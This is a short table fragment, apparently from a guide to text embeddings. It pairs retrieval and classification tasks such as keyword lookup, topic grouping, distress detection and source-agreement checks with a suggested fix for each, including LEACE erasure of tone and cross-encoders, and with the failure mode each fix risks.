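| Looking up names, drugs or error codes | Add keyword search | Matching emotional words in the query |
| Grouping documents by topic | Apply LEACE to a copy of the vectors, using tone labels | Erasing part of the topic |
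| Finding complaints or signs of distress | Combine a topic score with a tone score | Retrieving emotional texts on other subjects |
| Detecting abuse | Keep the full vectors and improve the training examples | Continued reliance on tone |
| Checking whether an answer agrees with its source | Use a model that reads both texts together | Missing a negation or a change of stance |
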